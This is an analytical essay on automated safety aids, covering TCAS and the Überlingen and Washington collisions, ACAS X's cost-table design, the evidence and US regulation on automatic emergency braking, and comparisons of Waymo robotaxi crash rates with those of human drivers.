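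The Tupolev's crew had some reason to act as they did. Their operating manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Germany's accident investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS, from ICAO's to the airlines', were incomplete and partly contradictory. The FAA had declined in 1989 to require pilots to follow RAs.

It is hard to say whether TCAS caused this collision or failed to prevent it. Without TCAS, the freighter would probably have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, so by that comparison TCAS induced the accident. But if both crews had followed their RAs, the aircraft would have moved apart, so the accident was also a failure to use TCAS as intended. Carpenter remarks that the distinction means much less in an actual collision than in a model, and Überlingen is an example.

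Regulators responded by strengthening the default. In late 2003, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow an RA even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Carpenter gives a good reason for allowing pilots so little choice: the safety studies show that TCAS helps on average, but pilots can't use them to tell when it will fail.

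The software changed too. As Katz and colleagues explain, the TCAS logic can go wrong when an aircraft behaves very differently from what the computer assumes, which was a factor at Überlingen. Version 7.1 checks whether the other aircraft is complying and, if it isn't, can reverse the instruction to the crew that is complying. It also replaced the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", because some crews had misunderstood the old wording and gone the wrong way.

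According to FlightGlobal, Europe mandated version 7.1 in 2015, 13 years after the collision. There had been warning signs before the collision, when pilots in the close encounters of the 1989 to 1993 evaluation obeyed the controller instead of TCAS. ICAO's safety material stressed the importance of following RAs, but the rules still allowed two crews to reach opposite conclusions.

### How often pilots follow an RA

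Researchers can measure compliance from radar data instead of relying on pilots' reports. The transponder sends details of each RA to the ground, where radar also records the aircraft's altitude, so researchers can compare the instruction with what the aircraft did. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, has done this. By the FAA's figures, pilots follow about 65% of RAs to climb and 70% of RAs to descend. One of the European estimates had assumed that one pilot in five would ignore an RA, but the real proportion seems to be closer to one in three.

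This makes a large difference when two aircraft with TCAS meet. Suppose that one crew receives an RA to climb and the other an RA to descend, and that each decides independently whether to comply. Both will comply in 46% of encounters, only one in 44%, and neither in 10%. If a crew that ignores its RA counts as having no TCAS, the risk ratios that Katz and colleagues cite (0.016 with two responding crews, 0.125 with one equipped aircraft) lead to an average of about 0.17. TCAS then reduces risk sixfold instead of 62-fold, and most of the remaining risk comes from encounters in which neither crew responds.

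That calculation is rough and could be wrong in either direction. A crew that ignores an RA may maneuver against it, as the Tupolev's crew did, which is more dangerous than flying straight on. But pilots probably ignore RAs most often when they can see the other aircraft and know that it will pass safely.

Nuisance alerts encourage that habit. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS has produced more of them as traffic has grown, especially around busy airports where some pilots keep their distance by eye. Pilots might be more willing to act on alerts if there were fewer of them. But TCAS consists of many interacting rules, and changing one can affect the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small revision needs extensive analysis.

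EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes two autopilot functions that Airbus has used to address the problem. One makes the aircraft level off more gently when another is near, because a fast climb towards a neighbouring aircraft's altitude often sets off an RA even though the climb is about to stop. The other flies the RA automatically unless the pilot disconnects the autopilot. This avoids late and mistaken responses, but it also makes pilots less likely to catch an RA that is wrong. The exchange seems worthwhile, given how poorly pilots can judge which RAs are wrong.

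### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The Associated Press's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) calls it the deadliest plane crash on US soil since 2001.

The jet's TCAS gave its crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision but did not issue an RA. TCAS does not issue RAs below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet.

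The designers set this limit partly because an instruction to descend could send an aircraft into the ground, a danger that Carpenter says caused particularly heated debate during the design of TCAS. Many aircraft also pass close to each other safely near an airport, so RAs there would often be a nuisance. The limit prevents some accidents that RAs would cause, but it also leaves some collisions unresolved, as the Washington collision shows. One accident is not enough to tell whether a lower limit would save more people than it killed.

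The NTSB put the burden of proof on those who want a lower altitude limit for alerts. It asked the FAA to study whether ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, could safely issue alerts at lower altitudes, and to require the change only if the study finds that it can, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*.

The NTSB asked straight away for another aid, ADS-B In, to be required. Aircraft in busy US airspace must already broadcast their position, using a system called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In is an optional receiver that can show those positions to other pilots. The NTSB wants every aircraft that must have the transmitter to carry the receiver too, with an audible alert. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had carried ADS-B In.

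That judgement is plausible, though it depends on what the crews would have done with the information. The helicopter's crew could have seen the jet on a display. The jet's crew would have had more trouble seeing the helicopter, whose transmitter was off and, investigators found, did not work anyway. Ground stations can relay the radar positions of some aircraft that do not transmit, so a receiver in the jet might still have helped. But the judgement concerns a single accident that is now understood in detail, and it is much weaker evidence of how many future collisions the equipment would prevent or how much it would distract pilots.

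### What voluntary use achieved, and what Congress has agreed

When a safety aid is optional, many operators may not buy it, as happened with ADS-B In. The FAA required the transmitter by 2020 but let operators decide whether to buy the receiver. Fabrice Kunzi, president of the equipment maker Avidyne, told AIN that people who studied the question at the time expected operators to buy the receiver anyway because its benefits were so large. In a survey of 100 US airline leaders by Acron Aviation, which owns a manufacturer of the equipment, 47% said their airline had installed it in some of its aircraft. Cost was the most common obstacle, and 26% named the lack of a legal requirement.

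Kunzi attributes the delay to airlines waiting for one another, since each benefits only once its competitors have bought the equipment too. This makes sense for savings in time and fuel. In a two-year trial at Dallas-Fort Worth, American Airlines used ADS-B In to shorten the gap between arriving aircraft by an average of 12 seconds, and an airport gains more from that if most arriving aircraft can do it. The explanation fits safety less well, because a receiver picks up signals from transmitters that other aircraft already have to carry. The first airline to buy receivers can therefore see most of the traffic immediately.

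After the Washington collision, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025 and the House passed the ALERT Act in the spring of 2026. The bills differed on which aircraft would need ADS-B In, on military exemptions and on ACAS X. On 7 December 2026, negotiators announced a combined bill under the ROTOR name. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft that must broadcast their position would have to carry a working receiver by 31 December 2031. The armed forces would no longer be allowed to turn off their transmitters on routine and training flights.

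IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) reported on 8 December that congressional leaders expected to vote on the bill as part of a larger package before the end of the year. The bill would give the FAA a year to propose the detailed rule. Larger passenger aircraft would need a receiver built into the cockpit, while others could use a portable one, and some operators could ask for up to two more years.

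As in 1987, Congress has responded to a collision with a deadline. The bill is stricter about ADS-B In than about ACAS X, although ADS-B In is the weaker aid. ADS-B In makes pilots aware of nearby aircraft, whereas TCAS and ACAS X also tell them how to avoid a collision. The NTSB wanted the FAA to make airlines install ACAS X in both new and existing aircraft, but the bill requires only a plan for it. This may be because airlines can buy ADS-B In now.

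### ACAS X: costs instead of rules

ACAS X selects the instruction with the lowest penalty in a large table, instead of following hand-written rules. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, describes each situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of both aircraft, the previous instruction and the time left before the aircraft come together horizontally. Katz and colleagues explain that a collision has a large penalty in the table, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA has a small one.

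Suppose, as an invented example, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an RA a penalty of 50. If the other aircraft is slightly below, the chance of a collision is 1% with no instruction, 0.1% with a climb and 0.3% with a descent. If it is slightly above, the chances are 0.4%, 1.3% and 0.1% respectively. The expected penalty for each choice is the chance of a collision multiplied by 10,000, plus 50 if the crew receives an RA. The sensors suggest a 75% probability that the other aircraft is below.

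| Instruction | Cost if the other aircraft is below | Cost if it is above | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 85 |
| Climb | 60 | 180 | 90 |
| Descend | 80 | 60 | 75 |

The computer chooses a descent because it has the best expected outcome when the position is uncertain, although another choice would be better if either position were known to be correct. A computer that used only the more likely position would choose to climb, and would be badly wrong a quarter of the time. TCAS works from a single position estimate in this way.

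The costs must also reflect what may happen later. Engineers calculate them with dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. Suppose that in one second the aircraft will be in one of two equally likely situations. The best choice costs 60 in one and 10 in the other, so waiting costs 35 on average. An RA now costs at least 50, so the computer waits. The engineers fill in the table by repeating this calculation for every situation, second by second. They allow for random changes in the other aircraft's path and for pilots who react at different speeds, whereas TCAS assumes a five-second delay.

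As a result, ACAS X may wait to issue an RA when two aircraft are level and at almost the same altitude, until it is clearer which will be higher. It can also issue no RA in some encounters where TCAS would issue one. But people still have to choose how much weight the optimisation gives a needless alert. In the example, one collision counts as much as 200 RAs. The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months tuning the system to find an acceptable balance.

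Testing of ACAS X included 279 scripted encounters and a nine-month operational evaluation, but neither could measure collision risk directly. If the system handled one kind of encounter badly, and that kind made up one in every 1,000, a random set of 279 would miss it about three times out of four. Scripted tests can target known difficulties, but not those that nobody has thought of. The safety case therefore has to rely heavily on simulation, as with TCAS. The researchers built their models of how aircraft behave near each other from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States.

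The baseline for judging a new system has also changed, from airliners without such equipment to TCAS itself. MITRE compared TCAS with unequipped airliners. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepted ACAS Xa because studies had shown it to be equivalent to TCAS version 7.1 in European airspace. This is a reasonable test, since nobody proposes to go back to flying without a collision avoidance system, but a new system could now be much safer than unassisted pilots and still fail this test.

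### Approved, but not yet in airline service

In May 2026, Bianco, a former FAA air traffic manager, wrote in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that ACAS X had been operating on commercial aircraft for years, and called it an AI system that regulators had already approved. A month later, AIN reported that airlines were not yet using ACAS X, even in Europe, where regulators had approved it.

Official documents support AIN's account. European Union (2025) legislation allows aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1, so an airline already using version 7.1 can comply without buying new equipment. Bianco is right about the approvals. International standards bodies finished the technical standard in 2018, ICAO adopted it in 2022, and the FAA accepts equipment that meets it. But Cam Morast, a product manager at the TCAS manufacturer ACSS, told AIN to expect ACAS Xa on airliners between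 2035 and 2040, because the FAA requires it only for entirely new aircraft types. ACSS hopes to sell the system, so Morast has little reason to exaggerate the delay.

Bianco also says that current versions compress the table with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and can be hard to check. The approved airliner version appears not to use them. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, describe a computer that reads values from a numeric table and interpolates between them. They mention neural networks as a subject of recent research into shrinking the table. Much of that research concerned the version for drones.

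ACAS Xa is still an AI aid in the sense used here, because engineers optimised its behaviour from a model. But it does not learn in flight, and the same situation always produces the same table values. Engineers can inspect any entry in the table and calculate what the computer will do, though they may struggle to explain in words why one entry is slightly higher than the next. A regulator who has approved ACAS Xa has therefore not accepted a system whose answers nobody can work out in advance.

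### How far the precedent reaches

Bianco's article was part of an argument about SMART, the FAA's new AI software for planning air traffic. Critics had objected to giving AI a role in air traffic control, and Bianco replied that ACAS X had settled the question. The article attributes the lack of public opposition to ACAS X to its developers, who limited its powers and spent 15 years checking it. That explanation may be partly right, but ACAS X has probably also avoided protests because airlines have not yet installed it. TCAS went through a similarly careful process and still caused years of dispute among experts.

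SMART does a very different job, predicting congestion hours or days ahead from about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It recommends changes to routes and schedules, which FAA staff must review. It does not control aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping them apart. The FAA awarded the contract for SMART in June 2026 to Air Space Intelligence, whose software already helps airline staff plan flights. Pope (2026), in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*, gives the contract's length as 12 years. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that the FAA began limited use around Washington on 21 September and plans to extend it nationwide.

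In one respect, SMART needs less proof than TCAS did. If SMART makes a bad plan, staff may reject it, controllers can still separate the aircraft, and TCAS is there if they fail. The only backup for TCAS is the pilots' own eyesight. But TCAS issues instructions only in the rare encounters where the other protections seem to have failed. Unassisted pilots are already in serious danger then, so an aid that sometimes makes matters worse can still be a large improvement. SMART influences ordinary traffic that would mostly have been safe anyway, so it has fewer accidents to prevent and many more chances to introduce a problem.

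TCAS's task is also easier to test than SMART's. For the half-minute before a possible collision, the positions and speeds of two aircraft largely determine what can happen, and engineers can simulate huge numbers of encounters. SMART has to predict storms, staffing and airlines' decisions, and its predictions may change those decisions. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) mentions sceptics who doubt that software built for airline planners can manage the whole of US airspace. According to one of the airline's managers, staff at Alaska Airlines were also sceptical at first but soon accepted the software as a decision aid. Their acceptance is encouraging, but it does not measure how good the decisions were.

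Few AI aids have benefited from standardisation as TCAS has. All manufacturers build to the same public standard, so aircraft with equipment from different companies can coordinate their RAs, and outside researchers can test the logic. The sepsis alert that spread through American hospitals had no such standard. Standardisation is most valuable when users depend on each other. When the Tupolev's crew did not follow their RA, the freighter's correct RA became fatal, but a doctor who ignores an alert does not make a colleague's alert dangerous. This dependence is a good argument for requiring every pilot to follow TCAS, but it does not apply to an aid that one person uses alone.

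Monitoring is easier to copy. Radar recordings of real encounters have led to several revisions of TCAS, and they would show a general decline in compliance long before it caused enough collisions to measure. Even so, Europe took 13 years after the Überlingen collision to require the software change it prompted. Monitoring is useful only if someone has the authority to act on the findings. If a developer updates an AI aid every few months, a process that slow would often reach a conclusion about a version that no longer existed.

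SMART differs most from TCAS in how the authorities intend to use its benefits. ICAO treats TCAS only as a backup, which air traffic services may not count on. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page description of the software, lists new capacity for airlines, cargo operators and new types of aircraft among the expected results. If the FAA schedules more flights because SMART can find room for them, controllers will have more traffic to handle when the software is wrong or unavailable.

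ACAS Xa may raise the same issue. According to FlightGlobal, it is essential to plans for closer spacing between aircraft, which TCAS cannot support. The ICAO rule would still require air traffic services to show that this spacing is safe without counting on ACAS Xa. No equivalent rule seems to apply to planning software. The FAA could at least compare traffic around Washington with traffic in similar regions that do not yet use SMART, looking at overloaded controllers and aircraft that come too close as well as delays.

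## Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. Airliner collisions were too rare for researchers to measure how many TCAS prevented, but American police record about two million rear-end crashes a year. Researchers could therefore compare cars with and without AEB on ordinary roads before any US rule required it. They found that AEB roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. The American dispute is now mostly about how well the required systems must perform.

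### From sensor to brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a camera, a radar or both to monitor the road ahead. Camera systems usually rely on image-recognition software trained on data, so AEB in many cars is an AI aid. The computer calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary car 40 metres away is two seconds from a collision.

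The system first warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing, it brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds braking force. In many cars the driver can cancel the braking by steering sharply or pressing the accelerator.

Automatic braking is harder at high speeds because the computer must start braking earlier. To stop just short of a stationary car, it must brake when the time to collision equals the speed divided by twice the deceleration. If the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second and a driver needs 0.9 seconds to swerve clear, then at 25 mph the computer can wait until 0.7 seconds before impact, when it is too late to swerve. At 50 mph, it must brake 1.4 seconds before impact, when the driver still has half a second in which to begin a swerve. Some drivers are about to change lanes anyway at that point, so the braking is needless for them.

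### Counting crashes with and without AEB

The largest comparison is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), which matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The MITRE Corporation, which also made the first estimates for TCAS, runs the partnership.

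Police reports don't show how far each car had travelled without crashing. The analysis therefore measured exposure by the number of crashes in which another car hit the studied car from behind. A car that spends more time in traffic should be hit from behind more often, whether or not it has AEB.

| | Ran into the car ahead | Another car ran into it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
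| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives a risk ratio of 0.42, or 58% fewer crashes. After the analysts adjusted for drivers, roads, weather and the age of the cars, the reduction was 49% (confidence interval 48% to 50%). It was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. Models that failed NHTSA's existing braking tests also did worse on the road, which is some evidence that a law based on track tests can select for better systems.

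The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reached a similar figure for rear-end crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule that made AEB compulsory, cites IIHS estimates of 50% fewer rear-end crashes and 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. PARTS found a much smaller reduction, 9%, in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

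PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), broke the results down by the worst injury in each crash. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Worst injury | Reduction in rear-end crashes | Reduction in pedestrian and cyclist crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash (for pedestrians and cyclists, any injury) | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
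| Moderate or worse | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

The figure for the worst rear-end crashes may be lower because AEB handles very high speeds and drunk drivers poorly. There were too few deaths for a stable estimate for fatal crashes alone. The same report mentions insurance studies in which some driver aids cut claims for injuries to other people by up to 24%. A smaller figure is expected there because insurers count claims from every kind of crash.

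PARTS found that AEB prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes when it was darker. It found no such difference for pedestrian crashes, but it had data on far fewer of them and could easily have missed a difference. A 2022 IIHS study found that AEB had no benefit for pedestrians on unlit roads at night. Since 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, current systems may be least effective when pedestrians most need them.

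### How such comparisons can mislead

AEB was an expensive option for years, and the people who paid for it may have been more careful drivers. Newer cars also crash less for reasons other than AEB, and by 2020 so few new cars lacked AEB that its effect was hard to separate from that of the car being newer. PARTS therefore estimated the effect of newness and subtracted it from the results for cars built from 2020 onwards.

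The rear-end result is much more secure than the one for pedestrians and cyclists. The raw counts imply a 26% reduction in pedestrian and cyclist crashes, which the adjustments cut to 9%. In both kinds of crash, the adjusted risk ratio is a little over a fifth higher than the raw one. If the analysts missed another bias of that size, AEB would still prevent more than a third of rear-end crashes, but the pedestrian version would appear to do harm.

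Some errors probably make AEB look less effective than it is. The records show whether a car was built with AEB, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had turned it off, AEB prevents more crashes when it is on than these figures suggest.

The method also can't show how much harm false braking does. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and PARTS would count that crash as a sign of more time in traffic. If AEB made a car 5% more likely to be hit, the true reduction would be 46% rather than the measured 49%. PARTS notes that studies using actual mileage support its choice of comparison, so the distortion is probably small.

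### From a promise to a federal rule

In 2016, 20 carmakers with over 99% of the US market promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would fit AEB to nearly all their new vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), they did so for cars and lighter trucks several years ago, and Stellantis completed the last stage, for heavy pickups and vans, in 2026. Unlike the makers of ADS-B In for aircraft, carmakers put an optional aid in almost every new vehicle without a law requiring it.

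But the promise set a low standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. NHTSA pointed out that most deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph. It also said that pedestrian braking might spread more slowly than earlier aids had, because it protects people outside the car. If buyers are less willing to pay for that protection, there is a good argument for a mandate, similar to the one for TCAS, which also protects other people's aircraft.

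Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127. From September 2029, every new car and light truck would have to avoid touching a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph. In tests at up to 50 mph, the car has to stop without the driver braking, while in the fastest tests the driver brakes too weakly. The car must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. Outside the tests, AEB must operate at up to 90 mph when there is a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph when there is a pedestrian.

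NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. It valued the benefits at between $6.2 billion and $7.6 billion, depending on the discount rate. One-seventeenth of the lower figure would still cover the estimated cost. The FAA's case for TCAS had a much smaller margin, since the equipment had to prevent six airliner collisions to pay for itself.

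NHTSA may have underestimated the costs. It assumed that most cars needed only better software and, after commenters objected to its software-only estimate, that 5% needed a second sensor. The benefit estimate is weaker. The field studies measured systems built to looser standards, whereas the 362 lives saved are a forecast for systems that can pass the new tests, and nobody has yet compared enough of those systems on the road.

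The European Union required AEB sooner but set a weaker standard. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required all new cars to have AEB that responds to other vehicles since July 2024. Since July 2026, the system has also had to respond to pedestrians and cyclists. The technical standard requires a car to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 25 mph. Above that, up to 37 mph, the car only has to slow down before impact.

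European drivers can switch AEB off, though it comes back on when they next start the car. The American rule prohibits any control whose sole purpose is to turn AEB off, except for law enforcement. A driver whose car keeps braking for shadows would therefore have less protection from mistaken braking in the United States, where the system must also act at higher speeds.

### The carmakers' objection

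The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, supported AEB but argued that the required speeds were impracticable with available technology. It said cars would have to brake so early that they would surprise the drivers behind and cause new rear-end crashes. The association and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). In November, NHTSA granted parts of the petitions but left the main requirements in place. The association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month at the new administration's request.

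On practicability, NHTSA had replied that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided both the vehicle and the dummy, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. This shows that the task is possible for some cars in some tests, but not that a manufacturer can guarantee the result for every model, in darkness as well as daylight.

The rule includes two staged tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake appreciably on its own in either test. Both situations are known to cause false alarms, but a car could pass both tests and still brake for an overpass or a truck in the next lane.

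NHTSA has investigated false braking in cars already on the road. In February 2022, it opened an inquiry into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, none of which reported a crash. Many of the drivers who complained were using cruise control, so AEB may not have been responsible. In 2024, NHTSA widened another inquiry to cover nearly 3 million Hondas, with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Such reports are unverified and incomplete, because many drivers never complain and a driver who hits a suddenly braking car may not know why it braked.

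### How much false braking would cancel the benefit

The United States has roughly 270 million light vehicles, and police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, or about 8,000 per million vehicles. If AEB prevents 49% of them, it prevents about 3,900. The false activations that would cancel this benefit are:

break-even number = crashes prevented ÷ chance that a false activation causes a crash

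Nobody has measured that chance well. It depends on how hard the car brakes, for how long, and how closely the next driver is following. The table therefore uses three values. Its last column is based on an illustrative assumption that the new standard would prevent a further 5% of the original crashes, or 400 per million vehicles.

| Chance that a false activation causes a crash | Break-even for present AEB, per car per year | Break-even for the upgrade, per car per year |
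|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.9 in 10 years | 0.4 in 10 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 | 4 |

False braking would have to be far more common than it is in present systems to cancel out the benefit of AEB. If 1 in 1,000 false brakings caused a crash, every car could brake falsely almost four times a year before the harm equalled the benefit. The Honda reports come to about 16 crashes from false braking per million cars over several years, while AEB of average quality would prevent about 3,900 crashes per million cars in one year. The harm would equal the benefit only if drivers had left more than 99% of the crashes from false braking unreported.

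The upgrade, which is what the carmakers objected to, can tolerate about a tenth as many false activations. If faster and earlier braking added one false activation per car every two and a half years, and 1 in 1,000 of these again caused a crash, the extra benefit would disappear. The calculation treats all crashes as equally serious and leaves out pedestrians. Crashes prevented at high speed are probably worse than the average crash, which favours the upgrade, but a false stop is also worse on a motorway than in a car park.

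The odds of avoiding a rear-end collision should improve as AEB spreads, because the car behind will often have it too and can brake in time. In aviation, by contrast, accidents caused by an aid may not become rarer as everything else gets safer. But the people in the car behind did not choose the aid that stopped the car in front.

### The rule in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that, in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA finalizes the change. NHTSA (2025) had already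 postponed by one model year its tougher consumer ratings for AEB, which would have rewarded carmakers for improving early.

Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, calls the delay unnecessary. Chase heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, and argues that carmakers should be able to meet the original deadline because 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. That is weak evidence, since a car could count toward the 90% by slowing 10 mph in a 25 mph test. Chase's stronger argument is that carmakers had over five years to prepare.

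If the rule would eventually save 362 lives a year, each year's new cars built to the standard would save about that many over their time on the road, so a two-year delay could lead to up to 724 more deaths. The real number would be lower because many cars will meet the standard early. It would be lower still if carmakers could have met the 2029 date only by making their cars brake needlessly.

In 2024, NHTSA argued that waiting for the market would cause avoidable deaths, and it required carmakers to install automatic emergency braking (AEB). Now it warns against a premature rollout and is asking the public for data on false braking and its dangers. Carmakers are most likely to have that data. When it wrote the 2024 rule, NHTSA considered requiring cars to record AEB activations, but it kept the two staged tests instead. Such records would by now have shown how often current systems brake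 unnecessarily and how often another car then hits the braking car.

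## Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers within a fixed area with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American service. According to Waymo's public safety page, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. To check the 82% figure, researchers have to compare crash records for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers, which are kept under very different rules.

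Driverless taxis replace the driver, so they are not automated aids in the sense used so far. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the driver still drives, and the field studies measured how driver and system perform together. A robotaxi has no driver to correct the software or to grow careless by relying on it, so the relevant measure is how well the software performs on its own. Waymo's remote staff can give a car information about a confusing scene, but the software does the driving. The default at issue also changes, because regulators must decide whether to allow the cars on the road, and nobody proposes requiring people to ride in them.

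### Two records under different rules

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, almost any physical contact counted. Human drivers in California and Texas have to report a crash without injuries only if the damage reaches about $1,000, and many don't report even those. NHTSA estimates that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes and well over half of crashes that only damage property.

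This difference is large enough to reverse the result. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), examined the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual driving, and some that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. That left 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. The researchers judged that an ordinary person would have reported, or might have reported, only 64 of them to the police. Counting only those 64, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Counting all 372, Waymo's rate was 7.4, almost twice the human rate.

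Another easy mistake is to compare a robotaxi's crashes per mile with the total number of crashes per mile among human drivers, since one crash can involve several vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but looks twice as dangerous when compared with their combined rate. In 2022, the national rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

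Yearly incident totals also mislead when a fleet is growing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 federal reports of automated-driving incidents with injury or damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and classes the trend as increasing. Waymo's driverless mileage roughly tripled between those years, so incidents per mile probably fell. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports the same pattern in Los Angeles, where Waymo's crashes tripled while the rate per mile fell.

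### Making the counts comparable

Waymo's researchers compare only outcomes that both records should capture fairly well: a reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. For reported injuries, they divide the human rate by 0.68 to allow for the 32% of crashes that the police miss. The 32% figure is a national estimate and may not suit every city. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes.

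Where the cars drive affects the comparison as much as how crashes are reported. Waymo excludes motorways from both sides of the comparison and takes the human crash rate from the counties where it operates. It then weights that rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

Teoh and colleagues read the company's description of each robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name, rather than estimating how many human crashes are missing. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. The judgement is subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. But one check supports it, since the federal files noted police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers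 called reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that towing is not a more objective sign of a serious crash. In the federal files, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

Both Waymo and IIHS count every crash in which a car was involved, whoever caused it. In a July 2026 case that The Machine Record reproduces, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital, so the crash goes into the federal file as a Waymo crash with a serious injury. The same rule applies to human drivers, whose benchmark also includes crashes they didn't cause. Counting involvement also avoids relying on the company's account of who was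 to blame.

### What the comparisons found

In Waymo's first large comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers, extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The current figures use the same method on nearly five times the mileage. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

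| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |

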